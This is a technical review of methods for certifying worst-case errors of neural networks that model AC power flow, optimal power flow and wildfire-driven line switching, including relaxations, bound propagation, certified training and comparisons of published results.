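The voltage at each bus of an AC grid is a complex number. If e is its real part and f its imaginary part, the active power flowing from bus j to bus k is

g(e_j² + f_j²) − g(e_j·e_k + f_j·f_k) − b(f_j·e_k − e_j·f_k)

where g and b are constants of the line. (This leaves out transformers and the line's own capacitance.) Every term contains a product of two voltages. The power injected at a bus, the squared current in a line and the squared voltage magnitude all have the same form, so each can be written as xᵀMx, where x lists all the real and imaginary parts and M is a constant matrix.

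To find the worst error of a network that predicts such a quantity, a verifier has to maximize xᵀMx − NN(x), encoding the network's ReLUs as before. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). Fixing every binary variable in a MILP leaves a linear program, which the solver can solve exactly, but in this MIQP it leaves a quadratic problem that may have many local maxima. The solver therefore has to split the voltage ranges as well as the neurons' two states, and there is no limit to how finely a range can be split.

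In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) describe an early attempt by Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis to find the worst line overload for an AC-OPF neural network on a 39-bus grid. The solver had not closed the optimality gap after five hours.

### A network that imitates the equations

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis verified networks that approximate the power flow equations rather than solve optimal power flow. These networks take the voltages as inputs and predict the squared voltage magnitude and the active and reactive power at each bus, and the squared current at both ends of each line. Such a network makes no decisions, but it can replace the equations inside a larger problem, such as choosing which plants to start up for the next day. If its predictions are wrong, the resulting schedule may violate limits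 that it appears to satisfy.

Unusually, the input domain contains only the voltages for which the network's own predictions fall within the grid's limits. Each load can vary by 50% either way. This domain suits the intended use because a solver using the network will only choose points that the network predicts are feasible.

A separate network was trained for each of four grids, with 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses. The networks have one hidden layer each, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 ReLUs respectively. They can be this small because they learn only a correction to a linear approximation of the physics.

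### Sequential targeted tightening

The method first replaces every product of two variables with a new variable. This makes the problem linear, but the new variables are no longer tied to the products they stand for. They equal the true products only if the matrix they form has rank one. That condition is nonconvex, so Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis replaced it with a weaker one, that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. They relaxed the neurons' on/off variables in the same way. This gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global optimum a solver can find.

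Even with one voltage, the eigenvalue condition can fail to bound a network's error. Suppose v lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the network predicts v² as 2v − 1. Its error is v² − 2v + 1 = (v − 1)², which is at most 0.01. If we replace v² with a new variable X, the eigenvalue condition becomes X ≥ v². This sets no upper limit on X, so the maximum of X − 2v + 1 is infinite.

We can bound X by multiplying constraints we already have. Both 1.1 − v and 1.1 + v are at least zero, so their product, 1.21 − v², is too. Replacing v² with X gives X ≤ 1.21, which lowers the bound on the error from infinity to 0.41. Likewise, v − 0.9 and 1.1 − v are at least zero, and their product gives X ≤ 2v − 0.99. This lowers the bound to 0.01, which is exact.

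These products are known as Sherali–Adams cuts. The difficulty is their number: the 14-bus problem has 398 linear constraints and therefore 398², or 158,404, possible products. Adding them all would slow the solver to a crawl. However, most of the products turn out to hold without being added once a few important ones are in place, and sequential targeted tightening exploits this:

1. Solve the problem with a small starting set of cuts, enough to keep the bound finite.
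2. Evaluate all the other products at the solution and find the ones it violates most.
3. Add only those, and solve again.
4. Repeat until the bound is below the error that the user can accept, or until the matrix is close to rank one, which suggests that little gap remains.

In an illustration on the 14-bus grid, adding 32 cuts over four rounds, 8 per round, was enough to make about 2,500 other constraints hold as well.

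Every round gives a valid bound. Any combination of voltages and neuron states that can actually occur satisfies all the linear constraints, and the product of two non-negative numbers is never negative, so no cut excludes such a combination. The solver therefore maximizes over a set that contains every case that can occur, and its maximum is at least the exact worst case. Each round only adds constraints, so the bound never gets worse, and a user can stop after any round and keep the latest bound.

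The argument assumes that the solver finds the true optimum every time. The semidefinite programs were numerically delicate, so Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis had to loosen the tolerances to 10⁻⁶, and the solver still had trouble converging in several tests. A strict certificate would need a separate check that rounding errors had not pushed the bound below the true value.

### Comparison with a commercial solver

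They ran ten rounds of tightening for each quantity, adding 150 to 350 cuts per round, and then gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, the same time on the original MIQP. The table shows Gurobi's certified upper bound divided by the tightening bound, so a ratio above 1 means tightening gave the tighter bound. Each row covers the five buses with the most connections.

| Buses | ReLUs | Power injection | Lowest ratio | Mean ratio | Highest ratio | Mean time |
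|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | active | 0.98 | 10.1 | 24.0 | 12 s |
| 14 | 25 | reactive | 1.5 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 12 s |
| 57 | 50 | active | 0.29 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 min |
| 57 | 50 | reactive | 0.37 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 min |
| 118 | 75 | active | 0.48 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 13 min |
| 118 | 75 | reactive | 0.40 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 14 min |
| 200 | 100 | active | 5.4 | 948.6 | 1,880 | 38 min |
| 200 | 100 | reactive | 1.8 | 273.0 | 617 | 43 min |

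Tightening usually gives the lower bound, but not always. For reactive power on the 118-bus grid, Gurobi's bound was lower on average, and for one bus on the 57-bus grid it was less than a third of the tightening bound. Both bounds are valid, so a careful user would run both methods and keep the lower bound. The ratios on the 200-bus grid are probably huge because Gurobi made so little progress there, and they do not show that the tightening bound is close to the true worst case.

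A ratio of two upper bounds can't show how tight either one is. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis set aside the values of the bounds because these depend on how the networks were trained, and they report no sampled errors to compare with the bounds. So for nearly all of these networks, we don't know how much of each bound is relaxation gap.

The exception is a voltage on the 57-bus grid, where Gurobi found the exact worst case and tightening came within 5% of it. This case was easy for Gurobi, which finished almost a hundred times sooner. The quantity to maximize was the network's prediction minus the squared voltage. Subtracting a square gives a curve with a single peak, so Gurobi had to split only on whether each neuron was on or off.

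The method's main limit is the size of its matrix, which has one row for each input and two for each neuron (one for its output and one for its on/off variable). The 200-bus network requires 399 + 200 = 599 rows, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis consider much larger semidefinite programs prohibitive.

*Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees* (2024) globally verified neural networks for AC power flow on 14-bus and 118-bus grids and found that building the physical equations into training gave better worst-case guarantees.

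### Switching lines off to prevent wildfires

The second study deals with a network that does make decisions. In dry, windy weather, a power line can start a wildfire, so some utilities switch off their riskiest lines and accept that some customers will lose power. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, describe the choice as maximizing

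(1 − α)·(share of demand served) − α·(share of fire risk on lines left on)

where the operator sets α between 0 and 1. Even with a convex relaxation of the AC equations, finding the best set of lines takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, and an operator has less than a day to decide. They therefore trained networks to imitate the solver. The inputs are the loads, the fire risk of each line and α. For each line, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the line stays on if the number is at least 0.5.

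Once the lines are off, the operator can still adjust the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The worst case is therefore a game between two players:

worst loss = max over network inputs, min over generator settings, of the load shed

The attacker chooses the inputs that lead to the greatest loss, but can affect the lines only through the network. The defender then redispatches the generators to minimize the loss. The attacker is a way of describing the worst conditions in the domain, not a real adversary. Loads can vary by up to 25% either way, and the line risks and α each range from 0.25 to 0.75.

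### Turning the game into one search

A maximum over a minimum is awkward to search because testing each attack requires solving the defender's whole problem. Chevalier and colleagues dealt with this in two steps.

They first relaxed the AC equations in the defender's problem. The voltage products become separate variables, as in the earlier study, but the equation linking them becomes an inequality that describes a cone. This makes the defender's problem convex, but also easier, because the defender can now use some generator settings that the real physics would forbid. The computed loss can therefore be too low, but never too high.

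They then replaced the defender's minimization with its dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. Suppose a load of d megawatts sits at the end of a single line that can carry 80 MW, and L is 1 if the line is on and 0 if it is off. The smallest possible loss is d − 80L, or zero if that is negative. In the dual, this loss is the maximum of μ·(d − 80L) over all μ between 0 and 1. The attacker's problem and the dual are now both maximizations, so a solver can choose d and μ together in one search. If d = 100 and the line is on, the true loss is 20 MW. A search that stops early at μ = 0.5 returns 10 MW, which is too low but still a correct lower bound.

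The full problem remains nonconvex because of the neural network, and the solver finds only a local maximum. Some other input might cause a greater loss, so this approximation can also underestimate the worst loss. Every source of error leads to an underestimate, so any valid solution is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst loss.

Both studies relax the AC equations, but they get opposite kinds of bound. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis relaxed a maximization, which gave the verifier extra bad cases to consider and so produced an upper bound. Chevalier and colleagues got a lower bound because they relaxed the defender's minimization, which gave the defender extra ways to limit the damage.

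### Twelve networks against random sampling

Chevalier and colleagues trained four networks for each of three grids. The largest network has 9.64 million parameters and, judging by that count, 6,144 neurons, compared with 100 in the largest network of the earlier study. For each network, they compared the search's result with the worst of 100 random inputs. They computed the losses below with the relaxed AC equations, after rounding each line to on or off.

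| Buses | Neurons per layer | Parameters | Loss found by search | Worst of 100 samples | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 32 | 4,370 | 2.89 | 1.99 | 1.7 s |
| 14 | 128 | 42,000 | 2.59 | 1.72 | 1.2 s |
| 14 | 512 | 561,170 | 2.97 | 1.90 | 1.9 s |
| 14 | 2,048 | 8.54 million | 2.28 | 2.05 | 8.7 s |
| 24 | 32 | 6,180 | 20.79 | 5.76 | 3.0 s |
| 24 | 128 | 49,190 | 20.44 | 6.37 | 1.0 s |
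| 24 | 512 | 589,860 | 20.79 | 6.79 | 9.4 s |
| 24 | 2,048 | 8.65 million | 18.98 | 7.30 | 7.1 s |
| 118 | 32 | 21,820 | 28.18 | 23.07 | 7.6 s |
| 118 | 128 | 111,290 | 35.77 | 28.88 | 11.1 s |
| 118 | 512 | 837,810 | 38.74 | 27.21 | 11.2 s |
| 118 | 2,048 | 9.64 million | 38.68 | 27.22 | 30.8 s |

The paper gives no unit for the losses. If the unit is the usual 100 MW, the worst loss on the 118-bus grid is about 3,900 MW, nearly three quarters of the highest load in the domain.

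The search beat sampling in all twelve cases, by factors of 1.1 to 3.6. Solving the redispatch problem again with the true AC equations hardly changed the losses, so the relaxation introduced little error for these inputs.

For the largest networks, evaluating a hundred random samples would take roughly as long as the search, so the placement of the samples is a bigger weakness in the comparison than their number. On the 14-bus grid, the search found its worst case by raising most active loads to their upper limits and lowering most reactive loads. A tester could have guessed that active loads should be raised, but independent random loads almost never all rise together. On the 118-bus grid, the two smaller networks lost only 22% and 24% more under the search than under sampling. Raising every load by 25% could account for that difference by itself if the same share of demand went unserved.

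The lower reactive loads are harder to guess. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that when there is less reactive power to carry, the solver that the network imitates can serve the same customers with fewer lines, so the network switches off more lines.

Another weakness of the sampling on the 118-bus grid is that it may have excluded some of the worst inputs. For many random inputs, the largest neural networks switched off so many lines that the redispatch problem had no solution. Chevalier and colleagues discarded these inputs and drew new ones, attributing the failures to the way they modelled the grid.

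It's also unclear how much of these losses the networks cause. A perfect solver would also shed load when demand is high and the operator gives fire risk a large weight. Measuring the network's contribution requires subtracting the loss under the best switching decision for the same inputs, which takes hours to compute for a single input on 118 buses.

### What a lower bound can settle

For a dispatch network, any bad input gives a lower bound on the worst case. Here, the loss also depends on the defender's best response, and finding that response is a nonconvex problem. A solver that found a poor response would overstate the loss. The convex relaxation prevents this overstatement, so the operator couldn't avoid a loss that the search finds by choosing a better redispatch.

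Suppose a utility will accept a loss of at most 20 on the 118-bus grid. The search found losses between 28 and 39 for the four networks, so all four are unacceptable over this domain. If the limit is 45 instead, these results don't establish whether the networks meet it, because the search might have missed an input that causes a loss of 50. A certified upper bound of 44 would prove that a network meets the limit of 45, but a bound of 60 would not establish whether it does, since the excess might be due to the relaxation gap.

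The line-switching study can show that a network is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Chevalier and colleagues accept this because no available solver could handle the full problem, and settling for a lower bound makes networks of this size tractable. Their solver uses only the network's output and derivatives at one input at a time, which a graphics processor can compute quickly even with millions of weights. An upper bound has to cover every input at once, so the verifier needs constraints for every neuron. If the largest network had used ReLUs, a semidefinite relaxation like the one in the earlier study would have needed a matrix with at least 12,700 rows, compared with the 599 that was already close to the limit.

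For future work, they propose adding a convex relaxation of the network to obtain an upper bound. That alone would not give one, because the defender's problem would still be relaxed. Relaxing the defender's problem lowers the computed loss while relaxing the network raises it, so the result could be above or below the true value. A valid upper bound would require restricting the defender instead, for example to a fixed redispatch rule that always respects the AC equations.

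### Upper bounds in 2026

No upper bound for a line-switching network of this size appears to have been published by late 2026. Much of the year's work on large AC networks has instead improved the search for bad inputs. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) describes a search for the largest errors of a power flow network with 7.5 million parameters on a 14-bus grid. The network's mean squared error was 0.0003 on the training data, averaged 0.7 on the inputs the search found, and reached 5.7 on the worst of them. The largest error in reactive power was 3.7 per unit.

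Parker also looked for the smallest change to a training input that would hide a voltage problem. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 per unit made the network predict an acceptable voltage at another bus, where the true value was no more than 0.90, below the limit of 0.94. The search held all loads fixed, so worse inputs probably exist, and Parker calls for rigorous verification methods. *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems* (Parker, Garcia and Bent, 2026) made the linear algebra inside such searches up to 15 times faster, so lower bounds take less computation, but the searches still don't produce upper bounds.

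*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses a semidefinite program to prove an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. In principle, this could be used to bound the error between tested points. But with hundreds of inputs, most of the domain is far from any tested point, so the error bound would be very loose.

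The closest thing to a certified upper bound for large networks comes from the annual verification contest. The AC dispatch networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. The contest's file format could not express sines and cosines, so the benchmark's designers built the AC equations into the network as extra layers that compute the violation. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that the violation stays below the threshold in 62 cases and found a counterexample in 6, leaving about 1% of the benchmark unsettled. However, the largest of these networks is about a fourteenth the size of the largest line-switching network, and each proof covers only small changes around a load profile with a known feasible solution. Giraud and colleagues cover a wide range of loads by passing bounds through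 the AC equations layer by layer, and they also use the resulting upper bounds to train the networks.

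## AC optimal power flow: training a network against its own certified bound

Engineers usually verify a network only after training it. If the bound is too high, they can narrow the input domain, or retrain and hope for a better result. Instead, they can include the worst case in the training loss, so that each weight update lowers both the worst-case and average error. A group at the Technical University of Denmark has worked towards this since 2021. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to find a worst case hundreds of times in one training run.

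### Penalties from the optimality conditions

In the group's first step, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis added the KKT conditions to the training loss for DC-OPF and kept the verifier outside the training loop. A second network predicts the multipliers, and the loss grows with how far the two networks' outputs violate the conditions. This penalty needs no solved examples, so they left half of their 100,000 load vectors unsolved. Training took almost three times as long as usual.

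The researchers tried several weights for the penalty and kept the network with the lowest exact worst-case generator violation. On the 118-bus grid, that violation fell from 572 MW to 209 MW, while the average violation on test samples rose from 0.66 MW to 3.01 MW. Choosing by the test average would therefore have rejected the network with the better worst case. A certified bound remains valid when it is used to choose a network, whereas a test score used this way becomes overoptimistic.

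Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, did the same for the nonlinear problem. A MILP still gives the exact worst generator violation, because the generator settings are the neural network's own outputs and checking them doesn't involve the AC equations. On a 162-bus grid, the worst violation fell from 2,771 MW to 899 MW. Line overloads depend on the AC equations, and the solver finished computing the worst overload only on a 14-bus grid, where it fell from 38 to 34 MVA.

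Lowering the worst case sometimes raised the average error. On the 39-bus grid, choosing the penalty weights based on the worst case instead of the average error cut the worst generator violation from 184 MW to 129 MW, but increased the average error from 0.70% to 2.17%.

### A mixed-integer program inside the training loop

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, put the exact worst case into the loss itself:

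loss = Λ₀·(average error on the training data) + Λ_wc·(worst generator violation over the whole domain)

The engineer chooses the two Λs, which are weights in the loss. Training the network to lower this loss requires calculating how the worst violation changes when a network weight changes, but a MILP can't be differentiated in the ordinary way. The method therefore solves the MILP at each step, records which neurons are on and off at the worst input, and holds that pattern fixed. This leaves a linear program, which standard software can differentiate. The method assumes that a very small change in the network's weights doesn't alter the pattern at the worst input.

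They also restricted the worst-case term to the weights between the last hidden layer and the output. In most cases, these weights affected the worst violation 8 to 10 times as strongly as those of any other layer.

The networks were tiny, with three layers of 15 neurons. The table gives the worst generator violation in megawatts for ordinary training, training with a conventional penalty on violations in the training samples, and training with the worst-case term.

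| Buses | Problem | Ordinary | Penalty on samples | Worst-case term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | DC | 741 | 459 | 419 |
| 57 | DC | 1,708 | 1,230 | 361 |
| 118 | DC | 2,374 | 2,334 | 1,801 |
| 162 | DC | 12,202 | 11,418 | 6,985 |
| 39 | AC | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 57 | AC | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| 118 | AC | 8,679 | 9,069 | 4,659 |
| 162 | AC | 13,342 | 13,141 | 10,305 |

Penalizing violations in the samples barely changed the worst-case violation on the two larger grids, and slightly increased it on the 118-bus AC problem. The worst-case term reduced it in every case, without raising the average error above that of ordinary training. On the 39-bus AC problem, the worst-case violation fell to zero, so no load vector in the domain makes that neural network exceed a generator's limits. On the 118-bus AC problem, it was still larger than the grid's maximum total load of 4,242 MW.

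The ordinary networks are also a warning about average error. In the 2021 paper, the ordinary network for the 118-bus AC problem had an average error of 1.07% and a worst generator violation of 266 MW. The one in this table had an average error of 0.42% and a worst violation of 8,679 MW. (The two papers may scale the error differently.)

Training with the MILP took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes without it, and that time would grow quickly with the size of the network. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also tried a faster method. They trained the network normally, then lowered the worst case in a second stage, using a term that discourages changes to the weights that matter most for accuracy. The second stage added 10 to 15 minutes and cut the worst violation by 20% to 30% on the 118-bus and 162-bus AC problems. On 162 buses the violation began to rise again after 25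 steps, so the engineer has to know when to stop the second stage.

Another approach changes the data instead of the loss. *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (2023) reports that adapting the training set during training can substantially reduce worst-case violations in AC-OPF networks.

### Predicting generator settings or predicting voltages

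Giraud and colleagues (first posted October 2025, since revised) replaced the MILP with bound propagation. They compared two kinds of network on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses.

The neural network takes the active and reactive loads and predicts each generator's active power and voltage magnitude, which are the quantities an operator sets. A power flow solver then has to compute the other voltages, the reactive power and the line flows. The solver iterates until it converges, but bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of operations. A verifier can therefore bound the network's predictions, but not the solver's outputs.

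The voltage network predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. Explicit formulas give everything else from these voltages. Currents are linear functions of voltages, and power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. Giraud and colleagues append these formulas to the network as extra layers with fixed weights, so the verifier can bound generator output, voltages and line flows. Each check needs only part of the network. For example, the current in a line depends on four outputs, the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at each end.

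The voltage network is also much faster, because it needs no power flow solver. It ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional AC-OPF solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

In exchange, the voltage network no longer guarantees that supply matches demand. A converged power flow delivers exactly the load at every bus, whereas the voltages a network predicts imply a delivery that may differ from the load. Giraud and colleagues measure this mismatch on test samples, but their certified results don't include it. Their statement that a verifier can check all operational constraints refers to the limits on generators, voltages and lines, not to the power balance.

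The same gap limits what a line certificate proves. The certificate shows that the predicted voltages never imply an overload. If those voltages correspond to slightly different loads from the real ones, the real grid will settle at different voltages, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting flows. Giraud and colleagues list certified bounds on the true power flow solution as future work.

### Bounds for magnitudes and products

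Bound propagation works best with straight lines, and the AC formulas contain two kinds of curve.

Limits on voltage and current apply to a magnitude, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the real and imaginary parts. Giraud and colleagues enclose it between two simpler expressions. Write M for the larger of |a| and |b|, and m for the smaller. Then

- the magnitude is at most M + (√2 − 1)·m
- the magnitude is at least the larger of M and (M + m)/√2

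For a = 3 and b = 4, these give a range from 4.95 to 5.24, and the true value is 5. The error never exceeds about 8%. An upper limit on voltage requires the first expression, and a lower limit requires the second.

Power involves products of a voltage component x and a current component y. If x lies between x₁ and x₂, and y between y₁ and y₂, then multiplying x₂ − x ≥ 0 by y − y₁ ≥ 0, as in the cuts of Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, gives

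xy ≤ x₂·y + y₁·x − x₂·y₁

Three similar inequalities complete the set, known as the McCormick relaxation.

The error of this relaxation is at most (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)/4. Suppose a voltage component lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current component between −10 and 10, both in per unit (multiples of a reference value). The bound on their product can then be too high by 1.0, or 100 MW on the usual base. If the current component instead lies between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.1. Useful bounds on power therefore require tight bounds on voltages and currents.

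### The bound as a training penalty

At each pass through the training data, the program starts from the full range of loads and propagates linear upper and lower bounds through the hidden layers and then through the grid formulas. This gives a ceiling for each generator, bus and line, and the program includes any excess over the limit in the loss. The calculation uses only ordinary arithmetic and comparisons, so the program can differentiate the ceiling with respect to every weight without a separate solver. The penalty also covers loads absent from the training data.

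Here Giraud and colleagues use plain CROWN, which sets its straight lines by a simple rule. Variants that optimize the lines give tighter bounds but would add an inner loop to every training step.

Training the voltage network has three phases:

1. For the first 50 passes, the loss contains only the prediction error and penalties for violations in the training samples, so that the network first learns to predict reasonable voltages.
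2. From pass 50, it also contains the certified bounds on voltage and current magnitudes.
3. After pass 300, it adds the bounds on active and reactive generator power. By then, phase 2 has narrowed the ranges that the product relaxation depends on.

The program updates those ranges every 50 passes during phase 3. At pass 500, it sets half the weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further. Training ends at pass 1,000.

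The penalty increases training time modestly. On 793 buses, training the voltage network took 28.3 hours with the penalty and 19.9 without it, a factor of 1.42. On 57 buses the factor was 1.12, and the power networks took about the same time either way. The MILP method had multiplied training time by at least twelve, on much smaller networks.

For each type of limit, the loss averages the certified violations over all generators, buses or lines rather than using the largest one. On the 118-bus system, the bounds were near zero after training for more than 70% of the generator limits, but a few generators still had much higher bounds. A loss term for the largest violation might reduce those bounds.

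### From yes or no to a number

For the final certificates, Giraud and colleagues use the full α,β-CROWN verifier, which adds branch and bound and works on the AC formulas themselves instead of the approximations used in training. The verifier can only check whether a violation always stays below a given threshold, so they run a binary search over thresholds to get a numerical bound.

The search keeps a lower end and an upper end, and the verifier tests the midpoint as a threshold. If the verifier proves the threshold, the upper end moves down to it. If it finds a counterexample, the lower end moves up to the violation found. If time runs out, the lower end moves up to the midpoint anyway, so that the search can continue with a higher threshold, which is easier to prove. The search returns the upper end.

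Suppose a network's exact worst case is 0.8 and the search starts from a proved ceiling of 8. The verifier proves a threshold of 4, times out on 2, proves 3, and times out on 2.5, which leaves an interval from 2.5 to 3. The 3 is a valid certified bound, but the 2.5 is only a threshold where the verifier timed out, and the exact worst case is far below both. A narrow final interval is therefore evidence of a tight bound only if its lower end came from a counterexample.

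Timeouts matter here because the solver's time limits were short, at 100 seconds for the 57-bus and 118-bus grids and 300 seconds for the two larger grids. For the exact DC results on grids of similar size, the solver had up to five hours. Giraud and colleagues say that more computation could lower some of the bounds on generator power.

### Results for the voltage networks

The table compares a voltage network trained without the certified penalty ("ordinary") with one trained with it ("penalized"). The observed figures are the largest violations among 5,000 test samples. Power and voltage are in per unit. The unit of the line figures is less clear, so they are safest to read only for zeros and large changes.

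| Buses | Limit | Observed: ordinary | Observed: penalized | Certified: ordinary | Certified: penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | active power | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 57 | reactive power | 0.18 | 0.20 | 63.06 | 3.90 |
| 57 | voltage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 57 | lines | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.00 |
| 118 | active power | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 118 | reactive power | 0.13 | 0.18 | 69.34 | 2.53 |
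| 118 | voltage | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 118 | lines | 0.00 | 0.04 | 8.25 | 0.61 |
| 300 | active power | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 300 | reactive power | 0.83 | 0.67 | 314.31 | 9.22 |
| 300 | voltage | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 300 | lines | 0.13 | 0.36 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| 793 | active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| 793 | reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| 793 | voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
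| 793 | lines | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

Every certified bound fell, most by a factor of ten or more. On the 57-bus grid, the bound on line violations reached zero, and on the 793-bus grid, the bound for active power fell by a factor of about 820.

The power networks also improved on the limits that a verifier can check. On 793 buses, the certified active-power violation fell from 38.86 to 4.11 and the generator voltage violation from 2.83 to 0.09. On 300 buses, the active-power bound fell from 29.73 to 16.50, but the largest line violation in the test samples rose from 1.20 to 1.77. No certificate covers the lines for that kind of network, so training against the generator bounds gives no protection against line violations.

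### Safer, or easier to prove things about?

Training can lower a certified bound by reducing either the exact worst case or the relaxation gap, so the 793-bus figures almost certainly do not show an 820-fold improvement in safety. The two-neuron network from the opening section, 5·ReLU(s − 1.8) − 5·ReLU(s − 1.9), has an exact worst case of 0.5 and an interval bound of 1.0. If training turned it into 2.5·ReLU(s − 1.8), the bound would halve to 0.5, but the exact worst case would still be 0.5.

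The bound of 3,820 for the ordinary 793-bus network can't be close to any physically possible violation. On the usual base, it would mean a generator 382,000 MW outside its limits, on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 MW. The bound of 53.0 on voltage would mean a bus at more than fifty times its normal level. A feature of the grid formulas that Giraud and colleagues describe probably explains part of this. A line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit turns a voltage error of 0.01 into a current error of about 50. The voltages at its two ends normally rise and fall together, but a relaxation that loses some of this link lets them vary more independently, and the formula multiplies the difference by 5,000. Giraud and colleagues describe the ordinary networks' power bounds as an explosion caused by loose relaxations.

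The penalty brought no clear gain in safety on the test samples. On the 793-bus grid, the largest active-power violation was 0.75 with ordinary training and 0.76 with the penalty. Of the table's sixteen rows, the penalty raised the largest observed violation in nine, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. Each grid had only one network of each kind, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

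For active power on 793 buses, the exact worst case lies between 0.75 and 3,820 for the ordinary network and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the penalized one. Because these ranges overlap, the ordinary network could be the safer of the two. A single load vector that made it violate a generator limit by more than 4.66 would prove that the penalized network is safer. A gradient search like the one Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues ran on DC networks might find such a vector in minutes and would be a useful addition to the comparison.

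The 2022 MILP method gives some reason to expect a real improvement, since it lowered the exact worst case, which involves no relaxation gap, on every grid. But apart from the one case that reached zero, the worst case fell by factors of 1.3 to 4.7. If bound propagation has a similar effect on the exact worst case, nearly all of the 820-fold fall comes from a smaller relaxation gap.

A smaller gap still helps, because an operator can rely only on proven bounds. A bound of 3,820 is useless for planning, while one of 4.66 (about 466 MW) is at least in the range of a large generating unit. Some of the new bounds are also fairly tight. For active power on 118 buses, the exact worst case must lie between 1.48 and 2.32, so the gap is at most 36% of the bound. On 793 buses, the gap could be as much as 84% of the bound, and it may well be large, because the voltage networks' bounds stayed high even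 in very small domains.

Giraud and colleagues point out that clipping a generator's setting to its limits would remove the generator violations. They argue that voltages and line flows need the stronger guarantees, because an operator can't set those directly. However, clipping changes the power entering the grid and therefore the flows, so the line and voltage certificates would no longer apply to the resulting state. A voltage bound of 0.35 is still far too high, since the permitted band is usually only 0.1 to 0.2 wide.

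### The price in unserved and oversupplied loads

Giraud and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the network follow feasible AC solutions more precisely, instead of just pushing predictions away from the limits. The results for the 793-bus network give reason to doubt this. With the penalty, its cost came closer to the optimum (98.8%, up from 97.4%), but the share of active load matched at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and the share of reactive load from 81.7% to 72.0%. Over the whole grid, the shares were still high, at 98.7% and 97.5%, because too much power at one bus offsets too little at another.

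One possible explanation is that the penalty favours networks whose outputs vary little, since bounds are tightest when a change in the loads hardly changes the predicted voltages. In the extreme, a network could output the same voltages, all within limits, for every input. It would pass every line and voltage check while ignoring customers' actual demand. This would not increase the certified penalty, which has no term for the power balance. Only the other terms in the loss train the network to match the real loads.

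The smaller grids don't show the same decline. On 57 and 118 buses the match per bus changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and on 300 buses it improved slightly. The trade-off may therefore depend on grid size or on a few very low-impedance lines. A certified bound on the mismatch would make the trade-off visible in the worst case as well as on average.

### Should a certificate cover implausible loads?

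Giraud and colleagues drew their load scenarios with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, since loads in a real grid tend to rise and fall together. Each load lies between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and averages about 76%. The difference between two loads has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Two loads at opposite ends of the range are 40 points apart, which is nearly seven standard deviations.

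The certificate does not account for the correlation between loads, because it covers a box in which each of the 793-bus grid's 503 active and 503 reactive loads varies independently. The box includes inputs where every second load is at its maximum and the rest are at their minimum, or where a town's active demand peaks while its reactive demand is at its lowest. Neither the training set nor the test set contains such inputs. Part of the difference between the observed and certified figures may therefore come from real violations at loads that no grid will ever have, rather than from relaxation or bad luck in sampling.

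This is a good reason not to judge a network by the box alone. Training against the box may also improve accuracy on loads that never occur at the expense of accuracy on loads that do. Some of the loads that never occur may have no feasible schedule, in which case even a perfect solver would break a limit. For ordinary days, 5,000 correlated test samples may be more informative than the certificate, especially about how often the network fails.

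But there are also good reasons to certify implausible inputs. The network acts on the numbers it receives, and a faulty meter, forecast or communication link can give it a load pattern that the real grid would never produce. So can a corrupted file or an attacker. A proof over the box also stays valid if the correlations in past data break down, which may happen just when an operator most needs a guarantee, such as when a storm cuts off half a region or a large factory shuts down without warning.

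Shrinking the range of each load, as Venzke and colleagues did in 2020, doesn't resolve the disagreement, because neighbouring loads can still move in opposite directions within the smaller range. A better domain would represent each load as a shared level plus a limited individual deviation. If the shared level runs from 65% to 95% and each deviation is at most 5 percentage points, loads can rise and fall together over nearly the full range, but no two are more than 10 points apart. Existing tools can easily verify a network over this domain, because the shared level and the deviations form a box, and one extra linear layer in front of the network converts them into loads.

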